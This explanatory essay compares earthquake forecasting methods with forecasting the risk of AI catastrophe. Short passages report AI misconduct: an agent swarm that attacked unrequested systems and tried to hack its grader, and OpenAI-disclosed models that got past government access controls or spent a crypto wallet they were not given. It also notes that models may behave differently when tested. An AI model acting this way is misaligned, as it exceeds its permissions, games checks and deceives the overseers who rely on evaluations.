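An earthquake can trigger more earthquakes indirectly, through its aftershocks, than it triggers directly. Suppose each earthquake directly triggers 0.8 others on average. Those trigger 0.64 more, which trigger 0.51, and so on. The total is 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4, so only a fifth of the earthquakes that follow are triggered directly by the first one. A sequence can therefore last much longer than the direct triggering from any single earthquake. Because these chains are hard to add up by hand, forecasters usually simulate thousands of possible continuations of the sequence and count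 how many include a large earthquake.

The ETAS model has no separate category for foreshocks. The size of each triggered earthquake is random, so one is occasionally larger than the earthquake that triggered it. Jordan and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 10%.

Of 26 earthquakes of about magnitude 5.5 or more in Italy over 60 years, six had a moderate foreshock within 10 kilometres in the three days before. That is 23%, close to the 24% predicted by an ETAS model. The agreement suggests that foreshocks in Italy are ordinary earthquakes that trigger a larger one, although 26 cases are too few to rule out a modest difference. On some faults under the oceans, foreshocks are far more common than the model predicts, perhaps because slow movements of the fault trigger both the small earthquakes and the large one.

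### A worked example

Suppose the usual chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more near the town is 1 in 10,000 a week, and a magnitude 5 earthquake has just struck. Paul Reasenberg and Lucy Jones of USGS studied aftershock sequences in California and published typical values for them in work from 1989 and 1994. Their formula resembles a single term of the ETAS sum, except that it counts the later generations of aftershocks as part of the first earthquake's sequence:

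rate per day = 10^(a + b(Mₛ − M)) / (t + c)^p

Mₛ is the magnitude of the earthquake that has just happened, and M is the smallest magnitude of interest. The typical Californian values are a = −1.67, b = 0.91, c = 0.05 days and p = 1.08. With Mₛ = 5 and M = 6, the top line is 10^(−2.58), or 0.00263. Adding up the rate over the first seven days gives:

0.00263 × (0.05^(−0.08) − 7.05^(−0.08)) / 0.08 = 0.0137

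With the background chance of 0.0001, the expected number of large earthquakes is 0.0138. The probability of at least one is therefore 1 − exp(−0.0138), or 1.4%. Moving the start of the seven days gives the later forecasts:

| When the forecast is made | Chance of magnitude 6 or more in the next 7 days | Compared with usual |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the magnitude 5 earthquake | 0.01% | 1 |
| Just after it | 1.4% | about 140 times |
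| One day later | 0.50% | 50 times |
| One week later | 0.16% | 16 times |
| 30 days later | 0.05% | 5 times |

Nearly two thirds of the increase is gone after one day, so a forecast that takes a day to reach the public is already badly out of date. A month later, when most residents have probably stopped thinking about the risk, the probability is still five times its usual level.

The Californian values are averages, and some sequences produce several times as many aftershocks as others. Forecasters therefore start with typical values and adjust them as they count the aftershocks in the current sequence.

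### Large gains, low probabilities

Seismologists call the last column of the table the probability gain, which is the current probability divided by the long-term one. Jordan and colleagues report that short-term models can give gains of 100 to 1,000, while the probability of a large earthquake usually stays below 1% a day. It stays this low because the long-term probability is so small. An earthquake that happens once in 500 years has a chance of about 1 in 180,000 on an ordinary day, and even a thousandfold increase raises this only to about 0.5%.

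In March 2009, more than 50 small earthquakes struck near Bombay Beach, at the southern end of the San Andreas fault. The largest had a magnitude of 4.8. California's official forecast had put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake on that part of the fault at about 24% over 30 years, or roughly 3 in 100,000 a day. The state's expert council held a conference call within four hours and estimated a 1% to 5% chance of such an earthquake over the next several days, about 100 to 500 times what the long-term forecast implied for the same period.

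The state's emergency agency took another day to pass the advice to its offices in southern California. No larger earthquake followed, which was the most likely outcome even with an estimated probability of 5%. From 1991 to 2011, the council's three-day estimates exceeded 5% only twice and never reached 25%.

A probability gain also depends on the area it covers. After the L'Aquila earthquake, researchers ran an ETAS model on the data available the day before. Across about 3,600 square kilometres around the epicentre, an earthquake of that size was 5 to 25 times as likely as the long-term forecast implied. Within the roughly 100 square kilometres where the tremors had clustered, it was about 100 times as likely. The larger area has a lower gain because it includes many places that the tremors hardly affected. Even with the higher gain, the probability for that day was far below 1%.

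A second method, based on how often moderate Italian earthquakes had been foreshocks, gave a probability of about 0.8% over three days. This was eight to ten times the estimate from the preferred ETAS model. The commission considered the difference only marginally significant because both estimates were so uncertain.

The published estimates of the three-day probability on the eve of the earthquake therefore range from about 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 100. Nobody gave L'Aquila's residents such an estimate at the time.

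### Italy's forecasting system

INGV began producing 24-hour aftershock forecasts on the morning after the L'Aquila earthquake. Its national system has run in real time since January 2013. According to Spassiani and colleagues, the system divides Italy into 8,993 cells, each spanning 0.1 degrees of latitude and longitude, or roughly 11 by 8 kilometres. The grid leaves out Sardinia, which has too few earthquakes to calibrate a model, and the area around Etna, where moving magma causes earthquakes that the models don't describe well.

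The system makes a new forecast every midnight and after every earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more. For each cell, it calculates the probability of an earthquake above magnitude 4 or 5.5 in the next seven days. It can also calculate the probability that shaking will reach level VI, VII or VIII on the Modified Mercalli scale, which is more useful to a mayor. INGV and the Civil Protection Department agreed on the seven-day period for practical reasons, but the system could also produce forecasts for a single day.

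Each forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts from three kinds of model. Two of them, ETAS and ETES, are epidemic-type models. The third, Short-Term Earthquake Probability (STEP), treats all the aftershocks in a sequence as the result of one main earthquake. If the three gave probabilities of 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.9% for a cell, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the combined forecast would be 0.4%.

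Averaging makes the forecast less dependent on the assumptions of any one model, but it can't correct a mistake that all three models share, and all three use the same record of recent earthquakes. Just after a strong earthquake, that record is incomplete because overlapping seismic waves hide many smaller aftershocks. Forecasts based on it therefore tend to be too low when people most want them, as Spassiani's team found in the 2016 sequence in central Italy.

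A user can draw a circle or rectangle on a map and see the current weekly probability for that area and a graph of how it has changed since 2009. This is close to the continuous information the commission wanted residents to have, but in 2023 only officials and their scientific advisers could see the forecasts.

### The United States, New Zealand and Europe

American forecasts are more open than Italy's. In 2005 USGS began publishing a map of California, based on the STEP model and updated hourly, that showed the probability of strong shaking in each square of a 10-kilometre grid. It now posts aftershock forecasts after earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more across the country, with probabilities for the next day, week, month and year. These forecasts start only after such an earthquake, whereas Italy's system also runs in quiet weeks.

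New Zealand has also published its forecasts, including during the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010 and 2011 and after the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake. Its scientists combine clustering models with long-term rates and a medium-term model called EEPAS, short for "every earthquake is a precursor according to scale". EEPAS uses increases in the number and size of smaller earthquakes to forecast larger ones months or years ahead. In tests on past earthquakes in California and Japan, it gave a gain of about 8, and combining it with STEP roughly doubled that. Clustering models can reach gains in the hundreds, but the gain from EEPAS lasts much longer.

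EFEHR, a shared European platform, provides long-term hazard and risk models for the whole continent. Short-term forecasting is at an earlier stage. In 2025 Marta Han, Leila Mizrahi and Stefan Wiemer published an ETAS model for Europe that takes account of the continent's long-term hazard model. A common model could help countries with too few earthquakes to calibrate their own, but it may fit any one region less well than a local model would.

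### Japan's megaquake advisories

Japan uses a simpler method for its largest earthquakes. When an earthquake of about magnitude 7 strikes near certain offshore faults, the government advises people to be ready for a much larger one over the following week. It estimates the probability of the larger earthquake from how often one has followed similar earthquakes around the world.

Japan issued its first advisory for the Nankai Trough, a long fault zone off its southern coast, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake on 8 August 2024. Of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide between 1904 and 2014, six (0.4%) were followed within seven days by a nearby earthquake of roughly magnitude 8 or more. Officials described this as about one case in several hundred. The usual chance of a Nankai earthquake was about 1 in 1,000 a week, so the estimated chance had risen only about fourfold.

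Officials asked residents to check their supplies and evacuation routes but to carry on with normal life. Many people bought extra water and food, some seaside towns closed their beaches, some high-speed trains ran more slowly, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia. The Alaska Earthquake Center's *Triggered earthquakes and (not) predictions* (2024) reported a surge in inquiries about the Japanese earthquake. The week passed without a larger earthquake, and the government lifted the advisory.

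A separate advisory covers the offshore trenches from Hokkaido to the Sanriku coast in the north-east. The government created it in 2022 because an earthquake of about magnitude 7 had struck two days before the great Tohoku earthquake of 2011. The standard probability of a megaquake in the week after an advisory is about 1 in 100, which is higher than the Nankai figure.

The government issued the first of these advisories on 9 December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori, and the second on 20 April 2026, after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off Sanriku. No megaquake followed either. The Hitavada's *7.2 quake strikes off Japan* (2026) reports another strong earthquake off the same coast in June, but that was long after the April advisory had ended, and the earthquake was far smaller than a megaquake. If the official probabilities are right, there was about a 98% chance that no megaquake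 would follow any of the three advisories since August 2024, so the outcome is almost no evidence about whether the probabilities are accurate.

Rikuzentakata, a coastal city that the 2011 tsunami devastated, surveyed 1,000 residents about the April advisory. The results appear in a local newspaper report by 菅野 (2026), *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*. About 58% of those who replied had known of this type of advisory beforehand, up from 39% in the survey after the first advisory. During the week, 34% said they had checked their emergency supplies, 30% had checked evacuation sites and routes, 25% had stayed ready to leave quickly, and 31% had done nothing. The true share who did nothing may be higher, since fewer than half of those surveyed replied and people who ignore advisories may also ignore surveys about them.

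Still, 90% of respondents wanted the advisories to continue. The city had opened a voluntary shelter, which six people used on the first night. Yoshio Nakamura, head of its disaster prevention bureau, expects residents to get used to advisories that are not followed by a large earthquake. He is watching whether they get into the habit of checking their preparations or of assuming they can safely do nothing.

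Officials also have to explain when an earthquake has not raised the probability. On 8 November 2026 an earthquake in Aichi Prefecture injured 24 people in a region that a Nankai earthquake would hit hard. News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* reports that an expert panel found no changes to suggest a Nankai earthquake had become more likely. The panel's chairman, Naoshi Hirata, went further and said, in the site's translation, that the earthquake "will not lead to a Nankai Trough megaquake". His statement was close to an anti-alarm under the commission's definitions, and the panel's finding did not support it. Unlike De Bernardinis in L'Aquila, Hirata immediately added that a Nankai earthquake could still happen and that people should prepare for one.

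## What makes an AI hazard rise or fall

Earthquake forecasters revise their estimated earthquake rate whenever a new earthquake occurs. AI forecasters who want to do the same usually have only a P(doom), a single probability of catastrophe. To convert it into a rate, they first have to decide how the risk is spread over time.

### From P(doom) to a yearly rate

If someone gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and spreads it evenly over 74 years, the rate is about 0.14% a year. Someone else may also give 10% but think all the danger falls in the next ten years, after which people will have either learned to control AI or failed to. Their rate is about 1% a year for ten years and zero after that.

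Suppose a safeguard takes five years to develop and then removes the danger completely. If the danger is spread evenly over 74 years, 69 of them are still to come when the safeguard is ready, and the total chance of catastrophe falls from 10% to 0.7%. If the danger is confined to ten years, half of it has already passed, and the chance falls only to about 5%. A safeguard that takes 12 years would still be well worth building in the first case but useless in the second. Crude measures that work immediately, such as delaying a release, are therefore more useful when the danger is high but brief, while slow work on institutions and basic research is more useful when the danger is low and lasts for decades.

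After ten years without a catastrophe, the first person should lower their estimate for the rest of the century from 10% to 8.7%, and the second should lower theirs to zero.

### When the rate grows

A constant rate is unlikely while AI is changing so quickly. If the rate starts at r₀ and doubles every D years, the expected number of catastrophes over T years is:

total = r₀ × D × (2^(T/D) − 1) / ln 2

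The probability of at least one event is 1 − exp(−total). The figures below are invented to show the effect of growth, not to estimate the real danger. They all start from a rate of 0.01% a year.

| Rate doubles | Yearly rate after ten years | Chance in the first five years | Chance in ten years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Every two years | 0.32% | 0.13% | 0.9% |
| Every year | 10% | 0.45% | 14% |

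With yearly doubling, half of the ten-year total comes from the last year. Halving the starting rate would cut the 14% to about 7%, but lengthening the doubling time from one year to two would cut it to 0.9%. Forecasters therefore need to know how fast the rate is growing even more than where it starts.

They can't learn this by waiting, because five years without a catastrophe would be by far the most likely outcome in all three rows. They have to look at what raises or lowers the rate.

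### Capability

Capability is the driver with the best data. One measure of it is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time skilled people need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours.

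If the hazard doubled every three and a half months, a rate of 0.01% a year would grow to one expected catastrophe a year within four years. There is no good reason to assume that the hazard grows that fast, even if capabilities do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes capabilities as "sources of risks, not risks themselves".

METR's time horizon trend looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two human testers would make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR used more skilled people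 for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

But successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

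In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's own measurements. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also showed weaknesses in judgement in METR's newer tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

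This gap probably matters less for cyberattacks than for research. An attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked, so hacking resembles the easily checked tasks that AI does best. Forecasters may need a different measure of capability for each scenario.

The doubling time could also shorten if AI speeds up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that progress had been drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason. METR's evaluators examined the question inside the company, and Newsroom America reports that AI may have doubled the pace of progress there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

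### Agents, open weights and defences

If every hour of an AI agent's operation carried the same small chance of a serious incident, running ten times as many agents for the same length of time would mean ten times the hazard. But agents can also work together. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could build a network of hijacked computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One incident can't show how the hazard grows with the number of agents, but it is a reason to doubt that multiplying the hazard of one agent by the number of agents is enough.

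Open weights raise the hazard because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model and remove its safeguards. A developer can't take back published weights, so the extra danger lasts until defences catch up, rather than fading within days or months as it does after an earthquake.

Keeping a model's weights secret only partly protects against its use in attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed lower attack costs to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models, so attackers don't always need the weights.

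Defenders use AI too. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than 1,000 flaws in a month. A patch protects only the people who install it, and it can show attackers which flaw to look for on computers that don't have it.

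As in the scenario-based risk models, these drivers multiply. If attackers make twice as many attempts next year but each is 40% less likely to succeed, the number of successful attacks rises by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). A forecaster who watched only the attempts would expect successful attacks to double. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but won't change their goals much. If so, forecasters can track familiar attacks by adjusting these drivers, at least until AI systems start to cause harm that no attacker intended.

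### Do AI incidents have aftershocks?

In an ETAS model, every earthquake temporarily raises the rate of others. Statisticians call any model of this kind a Hawkes process, and *Optimal Intervention for Self-triggering Spatial Networks with Application to Urban Crime Analytics* (2025) lists aftershocks, crimes and firing neurons among its uses. A common version for cyberattacks is:

λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ m × exp(−δ(t − Tᵢ))

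The background rate μ and the sum over earlier events work as they do in the ETAS formula. Each attack raises the daily rate by *m* at first, and δ sets how quickly that increase fades, so each attack directly triggers m/δ others on average. The formula does not include magnitudes, and its increases fade faster than aftershock rates do under Omori's law.

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) gives two good reasons to expect attacks to cluster: people discover new flaws, and malicious software spreads between connected systems. Only the spreading software is like an aftershock, because a new flaw is a common cause that can produce many attacks at once without any of them triggering another.

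Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, tried to separate the two. They fitted the model to 2,528 publicly reported attacks from 2021, and it implied that each attack directly triggered 0.61 others. They then added the dates on which a US government database had published new software flaws, and the figure fell to 0.36. Their fitted values divide the daily attacks as follows:

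| Attacks per day | Without published flaws | With published flaws |
|---|---:|---:|
| Background | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Prompted by a published flaw | not included | 2.0 |
| Triggered by an earlier attack | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Including attacks triggered indirectly, one attack leads to 0.61 / 0.39 = 1.6 others in the first version and 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.6 in the second. Much of the apparent contagion was therefore a response to shared news.

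Boumezoued and colleagues also simulated attacks that each triggered 0.71 others on average. The model estimated this number at 0.69 when it included the external causes and 1.04 when it left them out. Attacks multiply without limit when the number is above 1, so ignoring a common cause made a stable system look unstable.

The real data came from a list that one security expert compiles from public reports, so some clusters may reflect what journalists chose to cover. The attacks also happened before criminals had capable AI agents.

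Such agents were in use in autumn 2026. On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, although discoveries of flaws had surged. Three weeks later, the NCSC said there had been "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The first statement is about exploited flaws and the second about AI-assisted attacks, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that officials may recognise an increase only weeks after it starts.

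The NCSC's explanation suggests a common cause. Attackers in several sectors were using software made for authorised security tests, especially a program called Artex, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Some may have copied earlier successes, which would be closer to triggering. A criminal who imitates an attack and one who independently downloads the same program leave similar evidence, so a count of attacks can't distinguish between them. Researchers would need to compare the dates of attacks with the dates when the tools became available and when successful attacks became known.

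An AI incident could also make later ones less likely. Amodei cites the swarm incident as one of two reasons for slowing AI development, and urges every leading company to act as if it had happened to them. The basic Hawkes process can't represent a drop in risk after an incident, because in it an event can only raise the rate. Boumezoued and colleagues add a second phase, in which defenders patch flaws and isolate infected computers, and both the background rate and the contagion fall. A model of AI incidents would need a similar phase.

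### Forecasts that change the outcome

AI developers, governments and attackers can read a forecast and change the hazard in response, whereas a forecast cannot alter a natural fault. AI systems may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which could make the results less reliable.

A forecast is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent what it describes. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years and calls for urgent investment in resilience. If companies invest and the attacks fail, the warning will look mistaken even though it worked.

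A self-fulfilling forecast makes the event it predicts more likely. If executives hear that a rival will soon have a much more powerful model, they may cut their own safety testing to keep up. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned of intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to help develop ways to slow the whole field. A warning that an industry is badly defended could also attract criminals to it.

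Sometimes no published probability can be right. Suppose the chance of a serious attack on a power grid next year is 20% if its operators do nothing and 5% if they install an expensive defence, which they will do only if the official forecast is at least 10%. If officials announce 10% or more, the operators install the defence and the true chance is 5%, so the forecast is too high. If officials announce less than 10%, the operators do nothing and the true chance is 20%, so the forecast is too low.

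Officials can avoid the problem by publishing both figures, 20% without the defence and 5% with it. Both stay correct whatever the operators decide, and together they show how much the defence would reduce the risk. AI forecasts should be conditional on policy for the same reasons.

Conditional forecasts need careful wording. Governments might agree to a strict AI treaty only after a terrifying incident, so the chance of catastrophe could be higher in worlds with a treaty than in worlds without one, even if the treaty reduced the risk. A forecaster who wants to inform a decision should compare the same world with and without the treaty.

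Feedback also makes the risk models harder to build. Jackson and colleagues note that the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Modellers can add separate variables for each period, but then they have many more numbers to estimate. Or they can use a simple model and replace it often, though the experts at Jackson's workshop doubted that the field had the resources to do so.

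Stating the conditions of a forecast can also show what people disagree about. Amodei calls the size of the risks "something we could change with our actions" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) and thinks the right choices could make them very small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that this would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. They disagree about the chance of catastrophe if American companies alone slow down, and a single P(doom) from each would not show this.

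### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

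Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The company had not stopped its other research, so most of the work that leads to better models could continue.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland's group expected that this practice, if continued throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, they estimated delays of about two months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for office work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar result for superintelligence,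 AI far beyond human ability, but they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this is not independent confirmation. They explain that the delay is short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All of these delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

The growing hazard from earlier shows what such delays could be worth. Suppose the rate starts at 0.01% a year and doubles yearly, and a policy holds it at its starting level for a while before growth resumes:

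| Delay | Chance of catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---:|
| None | 13.7% |
| 2.5 days | 13.7% (0.06 percentage points lower) |
| Four weeks | 13.1% |
| Four months | 11.1% |
| One year | 7.1% |

These figures are also hypothetical, and they assume that the timing of the whole hazard depends on when capabilities arrive. They cover only ten years, so some of the apparent benefit is just a delay in the hazard.

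A delay can reduce the chance of catastrophe more if people use the time to improve security and alignment. If those improvements lowered the rate by 10% throughout the ten years, the chance would fall to 12.4%, a reduction about 20 times as large as the one from the 2.5 days. Anthropic gave security and alignment as its main reasons for the delay, so Lifland's estimate covers only part of what the company was trying to achieve. But one company's precautions would not lower the hazard from its competitors, and nobody has yet shown how much safer six weeks of work can make a model.

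### Earthquakes that people cause

Some earthquake hazards, like AI hazards, depend on human choices. Oil and gas companies in Oklahoma pumped large amounts of wastewater underground, and the number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more rose from one or two a year before 2009 to about 900 in 2015. The number fell after regulators restricted the pumping and low oil prices reduced production. Like an AI forecast, an earthquake forecast for such a region has to include assumptions about what companies and regulators will do.

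In 2016, USGS published a hazard map for the central and eastern United States that included induced earthquakes and covered only one year. The 50-year maps used for building codes would have been a poor guide to these earthquakes, because nobody knew how much wastewater companies would be pumping underground decades later. AI forecasters could also forecast over short periods, and publish a separate estimate for each policy under discussion.

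Earthquakes induced by injecting water underground are a closer comparison for AI than natural ones, but a fault doesn't adapt when a regulator closes the well above it. Criminals who lose access to one AI model can switch to another, so a forecast of what a restriction will achieve has to include their response.

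## Using small events to estimate and test large ones

Because large earthquakes are too rare to learn much from alone, seismologists use small ones to estimate how often large ones occur and to test their forecasts. Between January 2013 and May 2020, Spassiani and colleagues counted 172 shallow earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the area that Italy's forecasting system covers. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, as the Gutenberg-Richter law implies, about 1.7 of them should have reached magnitude 6, and two did.

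AI has had many small incidents and no catastrophe. Whether researchers can use the small incidents to estimate the probability of large ones and test forecasts of them, as seismologists do with earthquakes, depends on how the sizes of AI incidents are distributed and how well they are recorded.

### From 100 incidents to one very large one

Measured by energy instead of magnitude, the Gutenberg-Richter law is a power law, which means that events become rarer by the same factor each time their size is multiplied by ten:

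N(x) = N₀ × (x / x₀)^(−k)

N(x) is the number of events of at least size x, and N₀ is the number of events of at least size x₀, the smallest size in the record. The tail exponent *k* sets how quickly events become rarer as size increases. For earthquakes, *k* is about 0.67, because each one-unit increase in magnitude means a tenth as many earthquakes, each releasing about 32 times the energy.

Suppose a database holds 100 AI incidents that each cost at least $100,000, and *k* is 1. Ten of them should have cost at least $1 million, and one at least $10 million. For a cost of at least $1 billion, which is 10,000 times the minimum, the formula gives 100 × 10,000^(−1) = 0.01 expected incidents. If the 100 incidents happened in one year and nothing changed, an incident that large would happen about once a century.

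An exponent estimated from *n* incidents has a standard error of roughly k/√n, which here is 0.1. That small error grows with the distance of the extrapolation:

| Tail exponent | Expected events 10,000 times larger |
|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 |
| 1.0 | 0.010 |
| 1.1 | 0.004 |
| 1.2 | 0.0016 |

One standard error either way gives a sixfold range, from 0.004 to 0.025. Two standard errors give a fortyfold range.

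These figures also assume that the power law is the right curve. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, can look almost the same over the range of the data. If a lognormal curve also puts ten of the 100 incidents above $1 million and one above $10 million, the expected number above $1 billion is only about 0.0005, a twentieth of the power law's figure. A hundred incidents are usually too few to show which curve is right.

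### An attempt with cyber insurance claims

The closest real example comes from insurance. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate the frequency of cyber catastrophes, meaning single events that cost many organisations at least $1 billion in total. Only four occurred between 2020 and 2024, so the team used an AI model to search insurance claims from those years for smaller events with more than one victim, and found over 150. Because claims don't show the full economic loss, the team measured each event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year.

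A power law fitted the data acceptably, with a tail exponent of 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008), Maillart and Sornette had found a similar exponent, 0.7 ± 0.1, for the number of people whose personal data a single breach exposes. When the exponent is below 1, frequency falls more slowly than size rises, so most of the long-run loss comes from the few largest events. A record without those events will greatly underestimate the average loss.

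Henderson's team then extended the power-law line to estimate how often large events should occur. An event as large as the MOVEit data theft, the largest in their data, should occur about every four years, one ten times larger every 28 years, and one 100 times larger every 206 years. The last estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years. A lognormal curve fitted the data slightly, but not significantly, better than the power law. The team kept the power law because they wanted a worst-case estimate.

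Historical losses provide a rough check on the middle figure. Nine events of that size, costing at least $10 billion, occurred in the 28 years from 1998, whereas the fitted line implies about one. Henderson and colleagues still consider the line plausible, because 82% of the historical losses came before 2005 and victim numbers are only a rough guide to cost. If they are right, the rate of the largest events fell sharply within a few years, so five years of claims could also be a poor guide to the next 200 years.

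### What AI incident databases record

AI researchers mostly have to work from news reports. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* names three commonly used collections, the AI Incident Database, the OECD AI Incidents Monitor and the AIAAIC repository, each with its own definition of an incident. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. They warn that such a count depends on how often AI causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. If reports rise by 50% while use doubles, and the chance of a report stays the same, AI is causing harm 25% less often per use.

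*RiskNet* (2026) sorts news coverage into 54,386 incidents and fits a power law to the number of news reports about each one, with a tail exponent of about 2.53. The distribution therefore describes media attention rather than harm, since a chatbot's offensive joke can attract more coverage than a fraud that ruins several families.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses, rates incidents from 1 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. These ratings only rank incidents by severity, so nobody can calculate an exponent from them without deciding how many times worse a 5 is than a 4.

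Many incidents never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six conditions: someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it, and the report must then reach the database and be judged within its scope. If 70% of the remaining incidents met each condition in turn, only 12% would meet all six. Sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims is the most likely to be included. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event that anyone could report.

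The bias can also change over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), reporting increases with public interest in AI and decreases as journalists stop covering failures that have become routine.

If a database misses mostly small incidents, extrapolating from it makes catastrophes look too likely. Suppose there are really 1,000 incidents above $100,000, 100 above $1 million and ten above $10 million, and journalists report 10%, 30% and 90% of them. The database will contain 100, 30 and nine. The true count falls to a tenth with each tenfold increase in losses, which implies 0.1 incidents above $1 billion. The recorded count falls only to 30% each time, which implies 9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8, eight times too many. If companies hide their worst failures instead, extrapolating makes catastrophes look too unlikely.

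Seismologists avoid this problem by estimating the magnitude above which their instruments detect almost every earthquake, and excluding smaller ones. In Italy that magnitude is about 2.7. No such threshold is known for AI incidents, except perhaps those involving driverless cars. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions, and it also records the miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the news-based record with a much better one. The AI Incident Database had 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and reports arrived an average of 170 days late. They concluded that statistical models of such data could not determine the risk without expert judgement.

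### OpenAI's 19 cases

Developers can see failures that journalists can't. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for publishing cases in which its models acted against its intentions. By 16 October it had published 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task.

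Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, but OpenAI often found or disclosed cases months after they happened. More recent ones may still be undiscovered, so the dates don't show when the models behaved worst. The company has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs. That will probably increase the number of cases found even if the models behave no worse, just as a denser network of seismometers records more small earthquakes.

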